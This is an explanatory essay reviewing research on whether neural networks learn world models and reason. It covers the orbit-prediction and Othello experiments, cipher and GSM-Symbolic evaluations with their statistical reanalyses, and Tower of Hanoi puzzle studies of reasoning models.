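Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. At twice the distance, the force is a quarter as strong. Unlike Kepler's ellipses, this law also applies to cannonballs and tides.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Keyon Vafa and three colleagues at Harvard and MIT tested whether a model trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law of gravitation. Kepler and Newton could both predict orbits, Vafa says in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), but "what Newton offered was ideas that were able to generalize to new tasks".

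### Training on 10 million solar systems

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded positions every week or every six months. Each record had 1,000 positions with two coordinates each, which makes 20 billion tokens. They turned coordinates into tokens by dividing a range of 100 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the earth to the sun) into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometers wide. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next token.

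On solar systems it had never seen, the model's predictions had an R-squared above 0.9999. This measure compares a model's errors with those of always guessing the average:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. A planet doesn't move far in a week, so a high score could be easy to get. But compared with a rule that repeats the planet's last position, the model's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

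### Learning from a few examples

To find out what the model had learned besides orbits, Vafa and colleagues retrained it on small new tasks and examined how it extrapolated. A few examples fit many patterns, so every learner has to favor some patterns over others, a tendency called inductive bias. If pre-training had taught the model Newtonian mechanics, it should favor patterns that depend on the quantities in Newton's theory.

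The simplest version of the test involves a frog on a row of lily pads. The frog starts on the first pad and calls out each move: "left", "right" or "stay". A model learns to predict the calls from the earlier ones. The frog's current pad is the state, and different calls can lead to the same state. For example, "right, left, right" and "stay, right" both put the frog on the second pad. The test has four steps:

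1. Give each pad a label of 0 or 1 at random.
2. Retrain a copy of the model on 100 examples, each pairing a sequence of calls with the label of the pad where it ends.
3. Have the copy label other sequences.
4. Repeat with new random labels, for 100 copies in all.

Two scores then summarize the answers:

same-state score = P(same answer | same state)

different-state score = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

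A copy that always answers 0 gets a perfect first score but a second score of zero, so both scores are necessary. Two randomly labeled pads have the same label half the time, so even a perfect learner would get only 0.5 on the second score. The researchers rescaled the scores so that 1 is perfect.

With two or three pads, the models did fairly well. With five, the transformer scored 0.48 for same states and 0.68 for different states, although the calls it predicted were always legal. An LSTM, an older kind of network that updates a running memory after each token, scored 0.78 and 0.92. The LSTM's design seems better suited to tracking a frog, so part of the transformer's failure may come from its architecture rather than from next-token prediction.

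### Five false laws of gravitation

For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the star and planet, which determine where the planet goes next. These quantities vary continuously, so the researchers measured how similar two answers were instead of whether they matched. Each of the 100 small tasks was to predict a weighted sum of the quantities in the state. For comparison, they gave the same tasks to an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state as input. The transformer often gave similar answers for orbits with very different states, and different answers for orbits with nearly identical states.

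They also tested whether the model could predict the force itself. They retrained it on the eight planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1 percent of the points, and it predicted the force poorly at the rest. They then retrained it to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems, and used a program to search for a short formula that would reproduce its predictions from the two masses and the distance. They ran this search on five random samples of the predictions.

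| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1 / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of these resembles Newton's law, and three of them leave out the distance. The task was feasible, because the same search found Newton's law in all five samples when the predictions came from an oracle that looked up the two most similar known states.

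Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. This seems too strong, because the samples all came from the same retrained model and test set. More likely, no short formula fitted the model's predictions, and the search returned a different poor fit each time. Either way, the predictions didn't follow Newton's law.

To check whether the first model failed because its stars barely moved, being so much heavier than their planets, the researchers trained another model on 10 million pairs of bodies with more similar masses. They also made the test easier by revealing two answers from every orbit. The search still returned a false law, in which the force shrinks exponentially with distance.

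*Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026) contrasts the transformer with a network designed to represent bodies and the forces between each pair. Researchers did recover the law of gravitation from that network, but it had much less to learn because its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion.

### Just enough of the Othello board

The Othello results were also poor. Vafa and colleagues used openings that contained the same moves in different orders, so a model couldn't recognize a repeated board by checking which squares the players had used. The pre-trained transformer scored 0.70 for same boards and 0.62 for different ones. A transformer with no pre-training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict Othello moves had not helped.

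The researchers suspected that the models were grouping boards by which moves were legal. Two boards can differ in several discs and still allow the same moves. When the researchers retrained a model to write out the whole board, it often got some discs wrong, but the legal moves on its board frequently matched those on the true one. The test scores also supported this explanation. The transformer's different-state score was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves.

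These results seem to conflict with the experiments in which researchers read nearly the whole board from a model's activity and edited it. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) helps to reconcile them. Training a model to predict the next move directly rewards it only for representing the squares that affect that move. But other squares may matter later in the game, and attention lets the model reuse its earlier work, so training on later moves also rewards it for representing those squares now. The model also applies the same parameters at every move, so a mechanism that is useful at one point in the game operates at the others too. In the paper's Othello model, probes read the squares that didn't affect the next move with better-than-chance accuracy, but less accurately than the squares that did.

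Pre-training also helped the transformer more than the two scores suggest. When Vafa and colleagues retrained it to judge which color had more discs on the board, it was right 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for a transformer without pre-training. It had probably learned more about the board than which moves were legal.

### Whether retraining erases what it measures

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object that retraining can destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment, but used a linear probe to look for the force in the model before any retraining. On orbits outside the range of the training data, the probe's estimates correlated at 0.91 with the true force. A linear probe applied directly to the planets' positions reached only 0.45, so the network had made the force easier to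 read. After they retrained the whole model to predict forces, the correlation fell to 0.05.

They also looked at the neurons that retraining had changed most and found that these now carried less information about a planet's speed and its distance from the star, but as much as before about mass. Internò and colleagues blame the retraining data, in which every star had the same mass. That criticism applies to the experiment on our solar system, which has only one star. It doesn't explain the false laws, because the retraining data for those included stars of many masses.

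Retraining can fail even when a model has a good internal map. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained a model on seven kinds of geometry question about 5,075 real cities, and a map of the world appeared in its internal activity. Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. When Park retrained the model on distance questions about these cities, it could use them in distance questions but not in the other six kinds. When the retraining used angle questions instead, the model could use the new cities in all seven kinds.

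A poor result after retraining doesn't prove that a model lacks the relevant knowledge, and the probe result doesn't prove that the orbit model uses gravitational force to make its predictions. Vafa and colleagues chose to test retraining because people adapt large pre-trained models to new tasks, and knowledge that disappears during retraining is of limited use for that.

### Seven thousand unrelated tokens

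*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to the way Vafa's team turned positions into tokens. Each of the 7,000 bins starts with a random vector, so the model has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501 and far from bin 1. Liu's team applied a linear probe to the trained model's token vectors and recovered positions with an R-squared of only 0.86. At that accuracy, a circular orbit looks like a fuzzy cloud. A model needs accurate positions to calculate distances, and distances to calculate the force.

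They measured how this problem depends on the number of bins by training small transformers on simple waves. With D for the number of training tokens and V for the number of bins, the error in the learned map was roughly

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins multiplies the error by 2^1.33, or about 2.5, and it takes about 2.2 times as much data to offset this. With very large amounts of data, the error fell more slowly as data was added.

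This diagnosis is probably incomplete. Internò and colleagues used the same kind of tokens and could still read the force from a late layer, so the network must repair some of the damage during processing. But a correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R-squared of only about 0.83, so the representation of the force is far from exact.

Liu and colleagues then trained their models to take coordinates as ordinary numbers and output the next position as numbers too. Vafa's team had found that this worked less well than tokens. Small errors build up when a model predicts from its own earlier predictions, until the planet falls into the star or flies away. Liu's team fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so the model learned to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, numbers worked better than tokens at every training set size they tried.

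### The ellipse and the force

Even when the model predicted positions accurately, whether it represented the force precisely depended on how many past positions it was given. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for the force and the parameters of the ellipse, such as its length and width.

| Past positions the model could see | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
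| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The model with 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately, even though it represented the force less exactly. Liu's team think this is because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise than calculating from the last two.

One can see why a model with only two positions would represent the force. Over a short time step Δt, Newtonian mechanics gives

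next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

Suppose a star is at (0, 0) and a planet moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in one time step of 0.2, in units where the acceleration is 1/r². If the planet kept going in a straight line, it would next reach (1.020, 0.199). But the star pulls it inward by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, so it reaches (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places for a circular orbit. The model has to calculate this inward shift to predict accurately, and the shift is proportional to the force, so the near-perfect probe result is less surprising than it first looks.

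The calculation also relies on a simplification in Liu's data, where all the stars pulled equally strongly at a given distance. In Vafa's data, the stars had between half and five times the mass of the sun, and a model can't work out a star's mass from only two positions of its planet. It would need at least a third, so restricting it to two would not have fixed the original experiment.

These experiments qualify Sutskever's claim that predicting well means understanding the reality that produced the data. Vafa's team calculated each orbit from Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at a given time, and ignored the planets' pull on one another. Every orbit was therefore an ellipse, and the training loss did not favor learning the force over learning the curve. Liu's team, by contrast, generated orbits step by step from the force, and the model with the longer context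 still encoded the ellipse more precisely. So a model can predict accurately using a different description from the one that generated its data.

A model that has learned to fit ellipses has still found a real regularity, which is much more than a list of positions. If understanding is defined as having a reliable internal model of real regularities, it understands something about orbits. But it lacks the part of Newton's theory that applies elsewhere. If two large planets pulled strongly on each other, their paths would no longer be ellipses, and a model that had only learned to fit ellipses would mispredict them.

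A later paper, *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026), also found that a model can predict orbits accurately without learning the physics. Christou, Kar and colleagues trained transformers of about the same size on 100,000 simulated orbits, again using 7,000 bins. Some were also trained to predict angular momentum, which combines a planet's mass, distance and sideways speed and stays constant throughout an orbit. The extra task cut the average squared error of the forecasts from 1.08 to 0.14, though the plain model's results varied widely between training runs.

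Another version had a component that calculated how each body moves relative to the others. Its squared error in position was less than a third of that of a similar model without the component, but the angular momentum of its predicted orbits drifted further from the constant value. Christou and colleagues also retrained their models to predict force, using 25 examples per orbit. On a scale where 1 means that the predicted and true forces point the same way, the plain model averaged 0.34 and the best version 0.54, so even the best version was often badly wrong about the direction.

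### What orbits can show about language models

All these models were small and specialized, and none learned from language. A language model's training text includes Newton's law, explanations of it and thousands of worked problems, so the model doesn't have to discover gravitation from lists of coordinates. The evidence that Liu's models represent force also comes entirely from linear probes, which can find only what researchers already know to look for. Liu's team did not change the force inside the model to see whether its predictions changed, as other researchers did with the board in the Othello model.

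Vafa and colleagues ran a small trial with three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet in each of five simulated solar systems, along with the strength of the force at ten of those positions. They described the planet and its sun in the prompt but did not mention that the extra numbers were forces. The models had to fill in the numbers for the other positions. Most of their answers were poor, and the search for a formula never found Newton's law.

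The trial was too small to support a general conclusion, and newer models may do better. It also tested a different ability from the orbit experiments, because a model that had read about gravitation only had to recognize that the law applied to an unlabeled column of numbers, while the orbit model would have had to discover the law.

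## Rare ciphers and altered arithmetic problems

Outsiders can't examine the internal activity of most commercial language models the way researchers did with the Othello and orbit models. But they can change a question in a way that shouldn't affect how to answer it, and see whether accuracy changes. A model that follows a rule should do equally well whether the answer is an ordinary sentence or an odd one, while a model that relies on resemblance to its training text should do worse as the resemblance fades. Højer's ε measures this kind of stability for reworded questions. Two other sets of experiments, on ciphers and school arithmetic, are often cited as evidence that models don't really reason.

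### Decoding a shift cipher

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) worked out what errors the training objective, next-token prediction (also called autoregression), should cause. Biologists often explain animals in this way. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that stores thousands of seeds a year and has to find them again, does better on spatial memory tests than scrub jays, which rely much less on stored seeds. McCoy and colleagues predicted that models trained on internet text would do better on tasks that are common in that text, and on questions whose correct answer is a likely piece of text, even when likelihood is irrelevant to the task.

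One of their tasks was a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet and returns to A after Z. To decode a shift of 12, number the letters from 1 to 26, subtract 12, and add 26 if the result is below 1:

I: 9 − 12 + 26 = 23, which is W

Q: 17 − 12 = 5, which is E

X: 24 − 12 = 12, which is L

A cipher with a shift of 12 replaces each letter with the one 12 places later in the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A, so "Well" becomes "Iqxx". A shift of 13 is no easier to decode, but it is over 100 times more common in internet text. McCoy and colleagues encoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" with each shift. GPT-4 decoded the version with a shift of 13 perfectly, but decoded the version with a shift of 12 as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

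They tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on eleven tasks and found the predicted effects in many of them. The table gives some of GPT-4's results.

| Task | What changed | Accuracy, common or likely | Accuracy, rare or unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | The correct answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | The correct answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | The version of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
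| Encode with a shift of 13 | The sentence to encode | 21% | 11% |

GPT-4 also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

These results show that something besides the rule affects the output, but not that GPT-4 lacked the rule. Guessing whole sentences would almost never get an unlikely one exactly right, so even 13 percent accuracy means the model was doing some decoding.

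### Why unlikely answers are harder

A short calculation shows how the probability of a sentence can affect a task with only one right answer. Suppose a model decodes unreliably, and is left with two candidate sentences. The letters favor the right one by 20 to 1. A good predictor also considers how common each sentence is:

odds of the right sentence = odds from the letters × odds from ordinary text

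If the two sentences are equally common, the odds in favor of the right one are 20 to 1, so it has a probability of 20/21, or 95 percent. If the wrong sentence is 100 times more common, the odds fall to 20 × 1/100 = 0.2, and the right one has a probability of 0.2/1.2, or 17 percent.

People do something similar when they read bad handwriting. It helps when the evidence is poor, but it causes mistakes when someone deliberately writes something odd. If decoding were perfectly reliable, the letters would leave no doubt, and it wouldn't matter how common the sentence was. If this explanation is right, the effect should shrink as models get better at decoding.

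### Ciphers and reasoning models

A year later, the same team tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). They report that its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47 percent for the least likely answers to 92 percent for the most likely. In all four tasks where they varied the answer's probability, the model tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely.

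How common a task was mattered much less for o1-preview than for earlier models. For example, o1-preview formed acronyms from the first letter of each word with 100 percent accuracy and from the second letter with 99.9 percent, though the second-letter version took far more tokens. Some of the tasks may have been too easy to show a difference. On a harder sorting task, in which every word began with "i", o1-preview was better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order.

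McCoy and colleagues suggested that the effect remains because the model may favor likely text as it writes its chain of thought and lines of reasoning that lead to plausible answers. They thought letting the model run code might help. Many current systems can do this, and a few lines of code can decode any shift cipher, whatever the message says.

GPT-4 and o1-preview are now far behind the leading models, and results for newer ones are less complete. Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *STRATEGY-INDUCT*, tested models on encoded seven-letter words with every shift from 1 to 25. With a simple prompt to reason step by step, Llama 3.1 405B got 44 percent right, GPT-4o got 80 percent, and the 2025 reasoning model o3-mini got between 94 and 98 percent, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do. Since o3-mini averaged as high as 98 percent over all the shifts, it is unlikely to have done much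 worse on the rare ones. But the words were all likely strings of letters, so the experiment doesn't show whether o3-mini would do as well with unlikely ones.

Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions*, tested whether three small open models favor some shifts over others. They gave the models random letters, which contain no evidence for any shift, and recorded the probability each model gave to every possible shift. All three models clearly favored some shifts. One Gemma model put most of its probability around a single small shift, possibly because the traditional Caesar cipher uses a shift of 3. A person who had to guess without evidence might well pick the most familiar cipher too, so this preference isn't a mistake in itself. It would cause mistakes only if it remained strong when the letters did contain evidence.

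### School problems with new numbers

GSM8K is a popular collection of more than 8,000 school arithmetic problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of them into templates in which the names and numbers could vary, and generated 50 versions of each. They tested 25 models, most of them small, and gave each eight worked examples before every question.

One problem involves 62 toys: 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and some bouncy balls. The number of balls is 62 − 31 − 8 − 9 = 14. The same reasoning would solve a new version with 273 toys, including 64 blocks, 37 animals and 52 rings, which leaves 120 balls.

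Most models did worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered their accuracy more than changing the names. In another test, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a sentence that seemed relevant but didn't change the correct answer.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
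| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a new goal. They suggest that current models can't do this and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data. The evidence from changing the numbers in problems turned out to be much weaker than the evidence from adding irrelevant sentences, so the two kinds of change need to be assessed separately.

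### How much of the drop was chance

A score on 100 problems is imprecise. If a model gets each problem right with probability p, the standard deviation of its score is

√(p × (1 − p) / 100)

The small model Phi-3.5-mini scored 88 percent on the original problems and 82.1 percent on the new versions. If a model's true accuracy were 82 percent, the standard error of its score on 100 problems would be about 4 percentage points, and it would score 88 or better about 7 percent of the time by luck.

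Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, tested whether chance could explain each model's change in score. Only three of the 25 models were significantly worse on the new versions, and one was significantly better. Two of these four results may come from errors in the published figures, because Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b have exactly the same scores on the new versions as their instruction-tuned counterparts, despite very different scores on the original problems. Ivanova and colleagues found weak evidence of a real decline when they considered groups of models together.

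They also showed that the new numbers could be harder. The template for the toy problem requires between 85 and 200 bouncy balls, so it can't produce the original problem. They used Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy at plain addition to estimate that it would get all three sums right 82.1 percent of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6 percent with numbers closer to the original. That gap is most of the model's overall drop, though it comes from a single template. They don't consider an addition error a failure of reasoning.

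Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that the numbers stayed within a range that modern models handle well. They found most of the drops statistically significant, but their test treats a model's score on the 100 original problems as exact. They conceded that the drops would not be significant under their critics' assumptions, and said that extensive statistical testing would add little to their main point. This reply is weak because their main point depended on the drops being real.

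Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, used a better method, which takes into account that the 50 versions of a problem are related to one another and to the original. They reran 20 of the open models and found a significant change in accuracy for only eight. They also measured how large the numbers in each problem were, by adding up their logarithms:

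γ = Σ log₁₀ n

For the toy problem, γ is 5.1 with the original numbers (31, 8, 9 and 62) and 7.5 with the new ones given above (64, 37, 52 and 273). The numbers in the new versions were larger overall, and with this taken into account, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

The eight models also seemed to fail for different reasons. The change disappeared for phi-2 when it could write a short program to do the arithmetic. For the smallest Gemma model, it disappeared when the worked examples began by listing the given quantities, which suggests the model had trouble tracking which number belonged to which quantity. Długosz and colleagues thought two others, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, were probably repeating patterns from their training data. So Mirzadeh and colleagues' explanation may be right for some models, but their results don't support it as a general account.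 Długosz and colleagues tested only models with under 30 billion parameters, and they inferred the causes from the models' behavior without looking inside the networks.

### Five small kiwis

Adding irrelevant sentences lowered scores by far more than chance would explain, and Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that all 25 models did significantly worse. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five and answered 185.

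The models could have taken the sentence as a hint to leave out the small ones, since people rarely mention a fact for no reason. That explanation is less convincing for another problem, in which Liam buys school supplies for a total of $291 at prices described as current. The question is what he should pay now, but the problem also states that prices were 10 percent lower last year. The answer from o1-preview was $261.90, which is last year's price.

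*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a LessWrong post, tested the objection about hints. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their problems with irrelevant sentences, so the post used new ones written by Claude Opus 4.6, of which 945 were usable. Accuracy on these fell about as much as in the original paper. The post then excluded problems if GPT-5.5 judged that a reasonable person might think the added sentence mattered, which left only 117. One of the remaining problems mentioned that four of the boys were siblings of some of the girls. An excluded one mentioned that three of a basketball player's shots had later been reclassified as two-pointers.

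On the 117 remaining problems, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored at most 2 percentage points lower with the extra sentence than without it, and none of the differences was significant. GPT-4o's result is the most informative because the 2024 study also tested that model. This result suggests that much of the original drop came from sentences that were not clearly irrelevant.

GPT-5.5, which did the filtering, is also a language model, and it may have labeled as ambiguous the very sentences that tend to mislead language models. When a second model judged the problems, it kept 36 percent of them instead of 12 percent, and the drop still disappeared. But the two judges agreed only modestly, and ratings from people would be more convincing. The kiwi problem would probably not have passed the filter, although most adults would get it right.

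### Test questions in the training data

Mirzadeh and colleagues also suggested that some GSM8K problems had ended up in the models' training data, which is known as contamination. A model that has memorized an answer can give it without solving the problem, which would explain why models scored better on the original problems than on the new versions.

The size of the gap reveals little about how much a model has memorized. Let a be a model's accuracy on new problems and m the fraction of test problems whose answers it remembers. Then

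score on the test = m + (1 − m) × a

gap = m × (1 − a)

With a = 0.80 and a fifth of the answers memorized, the gap is 4 points. With a = 0.95, a model that had memorized half the answers would show a gap of only 2.5 points, which a test of 100 problems can't reliably detect. So GPT-4o's tiny drop shows that it could solve the problems without relying on remembered answers, but GSM8K may still have been in its training data.

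New versions of a test can also end up in training data once they are public. The GSM-Symbolic problems have been on the internet since 2024, so models from 2026 may have trained on them. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* added new sentences to these problems, but the underlying problems were old. Its results are good evidence that the added sentences no longer mislead the models, but weaker evidence that the models can solve unfamiliar arithmetic problems.

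### Whether people show the same pattern

Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that the scores of a schoolchild with real mathematical understanding wouldn't vary so much when only the names changed, but they did not test any schoolchildren. People are also slower and less accurate with unfamiliar material. They forget to carry digits and copy numbers wrongly. Ivanova and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B's accuracy at addition also fell with more digits and more carrying. Children can be misled by irrelevant numbers too. When researchers in Grenoble told primary-school pupils around 1980 that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, most of the pupils calculated an age.

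A drop in accuracy therefore doesn't by itself distinguish a model from a person who reasons imperfectly. The form of the errors may be more informative. Someone decoding a shift of 12 with pencil and paper would mostly get single letters wrong, producing something like "Wekl, it was not exactly planned". GPT-4's sentence about the apocalypse is fluent English, but only its fourth word, "not", matches the original. This looks more like a guess at what someone might write than a slip in a letter-by-letter procedure. A person who skipped the procedure and guessed from a few letters might make the same kind of error, but GPT-4's answer shows at least that it didn't carry out the procedure reliably.

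Reasoning models look more like a person working with pencil and paper, because they write out intermediate steps. o1-preview used more tokens when the answer was unlikely, but it still got more than half of the least likely messages wrong. For ciphers, the remaining difference between models and careful people may be mainly one of degree, but confirming this would require testing current models and people on the same unlikely messages.

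### Mitchell on measuring machine cognition

In *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (Quanta Magazine, August 2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that AI researchers need better experimental methods. She calls AI an "alien" kind of intelligence and thinks researchers should study it as psychologists study babies and animals, who can't explain how they reach their answers either. She made the same case in a 2025 conference lecture, *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*.

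Mitchell's main example is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner, or when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans was stopping when he saw unconscious signals in people's faces. Mitchell compares this with an AI system that did well on questions about scientific diagrams. When researchers removed the diagrams, it could still answer the questions, apparently because their wording revealed the answers.

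Mitchell proposes six principles for such research:

- Watch for the tendency to see human qualities in anything that writes fluently.
- Be skeptical of hypotheses, including one's own, and run control experiments.
- Vary the test questions to see whether success carries over.
- Investigate how a system gets its results.
- Distinguish performance from competence.
- Study errors and publish negative results.

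The cipher and arithmetic experiments follow the third principle, but GSM-Symbolic did not fully follow the second. It did not control for the size of the numbers or check that readers would agree its irrelevant sentences were irrelevant. Mitchell also complains that AI researchers rarely repeat one another's experiments, but in this case they did, and the reruns greatly weakened the original conclusion.

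Performance is what someone does on a test, and competence is what they are able to do. A student who has memorized a textbook solution can answer correctly without understanding it, and one who freezes in an exam may miss a problem they know how to solve. Models can also fail at tasks they are able to do. When Chen, Huang and Chen prompted o3-mini to choose a strategy before decoding the cipher, its score at the highest reasoning setting fell from 98 to 25 percent. They attribute the drop mainly to answers in the wrong format, so the lower score is weak evidence of whether the model could decode the cipher.

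Mitchell admits that it has become hard to say what counts as a fair test of transfer, the use of a skill in a new area. In 2021 she could point to a program that mastered an Atari game but had to start learning again if someone moved the paddle slightly. Current models are, in her phrase, "trained on everything", and outsiders don't know exactly what that includes. A question that seems new may therefore resemble something in the training data.

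She is also cautious about the word "understanding", and mentions a philosopher who distinguished 25 types of it. She says a chatbot can write a coherent short story and then give strange answers to questions about its plot. She suggests that deep understanding may mean succeeding on many such dimensions at once. By that standard, a high score on school arithmetic or a failure on a rare cipher would, on its own, be limited evidence about whether a model understands.

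## The Tower of Hanoi and long chains of steps

The Tower of Hanoi, a 19th-century puzzle, can take thousands of steps, all under the same simple rules, while a school arithmetic problem takes only a few. The puzzle therefore tests how long a model can follow a procedure without a mistake. In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models fail at it completely once there are enough disks, and many critics took this as proof that the models don't reason.

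### The puzzle and its solution

The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first one, with the largest disk at the bottom. The aim is to move the stack to the third peg. Each move takes the top disk from one peg and puts it on another, and a disk can't go on top of a smaller one.

The usual solution is recursive, which means that it solves the puzzle by solving smaller copies of it. To move N disks:

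1. Move the top N − 1 disks to the spare peg.
2. Move the largest disk to the third peg.
3. Move the other N − 1 disks on top of it.

Moving N disks therefore takes twice as many moves as N − 1 disks, plus one:

M(N) = 2 × M(N − 1) + 1 = 2^N − 1

Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255, ten take 1,023 and twenty take 1,048,575.

Another rule solves the puzzle without recursion. With an even number of disks, the solver alternates between moving the smallest disk to the next peg (returning to the first peg after the third) and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. Anyone who can see the current position and remember the last move can follow this rule without planning ahead.

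### Apple's four puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, chose puzzles because they could adjust the size while keeping the rules fixed. Besides the Tower of Hanoi, they used three others:

- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding or jumping into a single gap, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there.
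- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of lettered blocks.

"The Illusion of Thinking" mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its chain of thought, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. It also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move.

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the largest, both kinds scored zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Their chains of thought grew longer as the puzzles grew, but became shorter near the point of collapse, even though most models were far below their token limits.

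Difficulty depended on more than the number of moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its chain of thought almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the internet.

They then put the recursive solution to the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out, and performance did not improve. They reported the same for Checker Jumping, but that result is weaker evidence because the pseudocode they supplied was a search that tries moves and undoes those that fail, so the model still had to find the solution. They concluded that reasoning models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds".

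### Output limits and impossible crossings

The most widely shared reply was Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote. According to The Decoder, Lawsen intended it as a joke and it contains many mistakes, but some of its objections are serious.

One explanation for the failures is that the models reached their token limit. Each move takes about 10 tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens allows about 12 disks. Shojaee and colleagues accepted this explanation for the largest puzzles and removed those with more than 12 disks. But the full list of moves for eight disks needs only about 2,550 tokens, and the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. Lawsen also cites a replication in which a model stopped early, saying "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here", which would explain an unfinished list but not an illegal move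 near the start.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, by Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (July 2025), tested the explanation directly. It asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and started each new prompt from the position the model had reached, so no answer had to be long. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling with as few as four disks and often moving disks legally back and forth without making progress.

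The objection about River Crossing was correct. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the original study counted the models' failures there as errors. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases and replied that most models already failed with three pairs.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable versions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. This takes 197 crossings but almost no search, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over one pair at a time, so that every actor is always with their own agent. The model had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences work. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning a puzzle requires.

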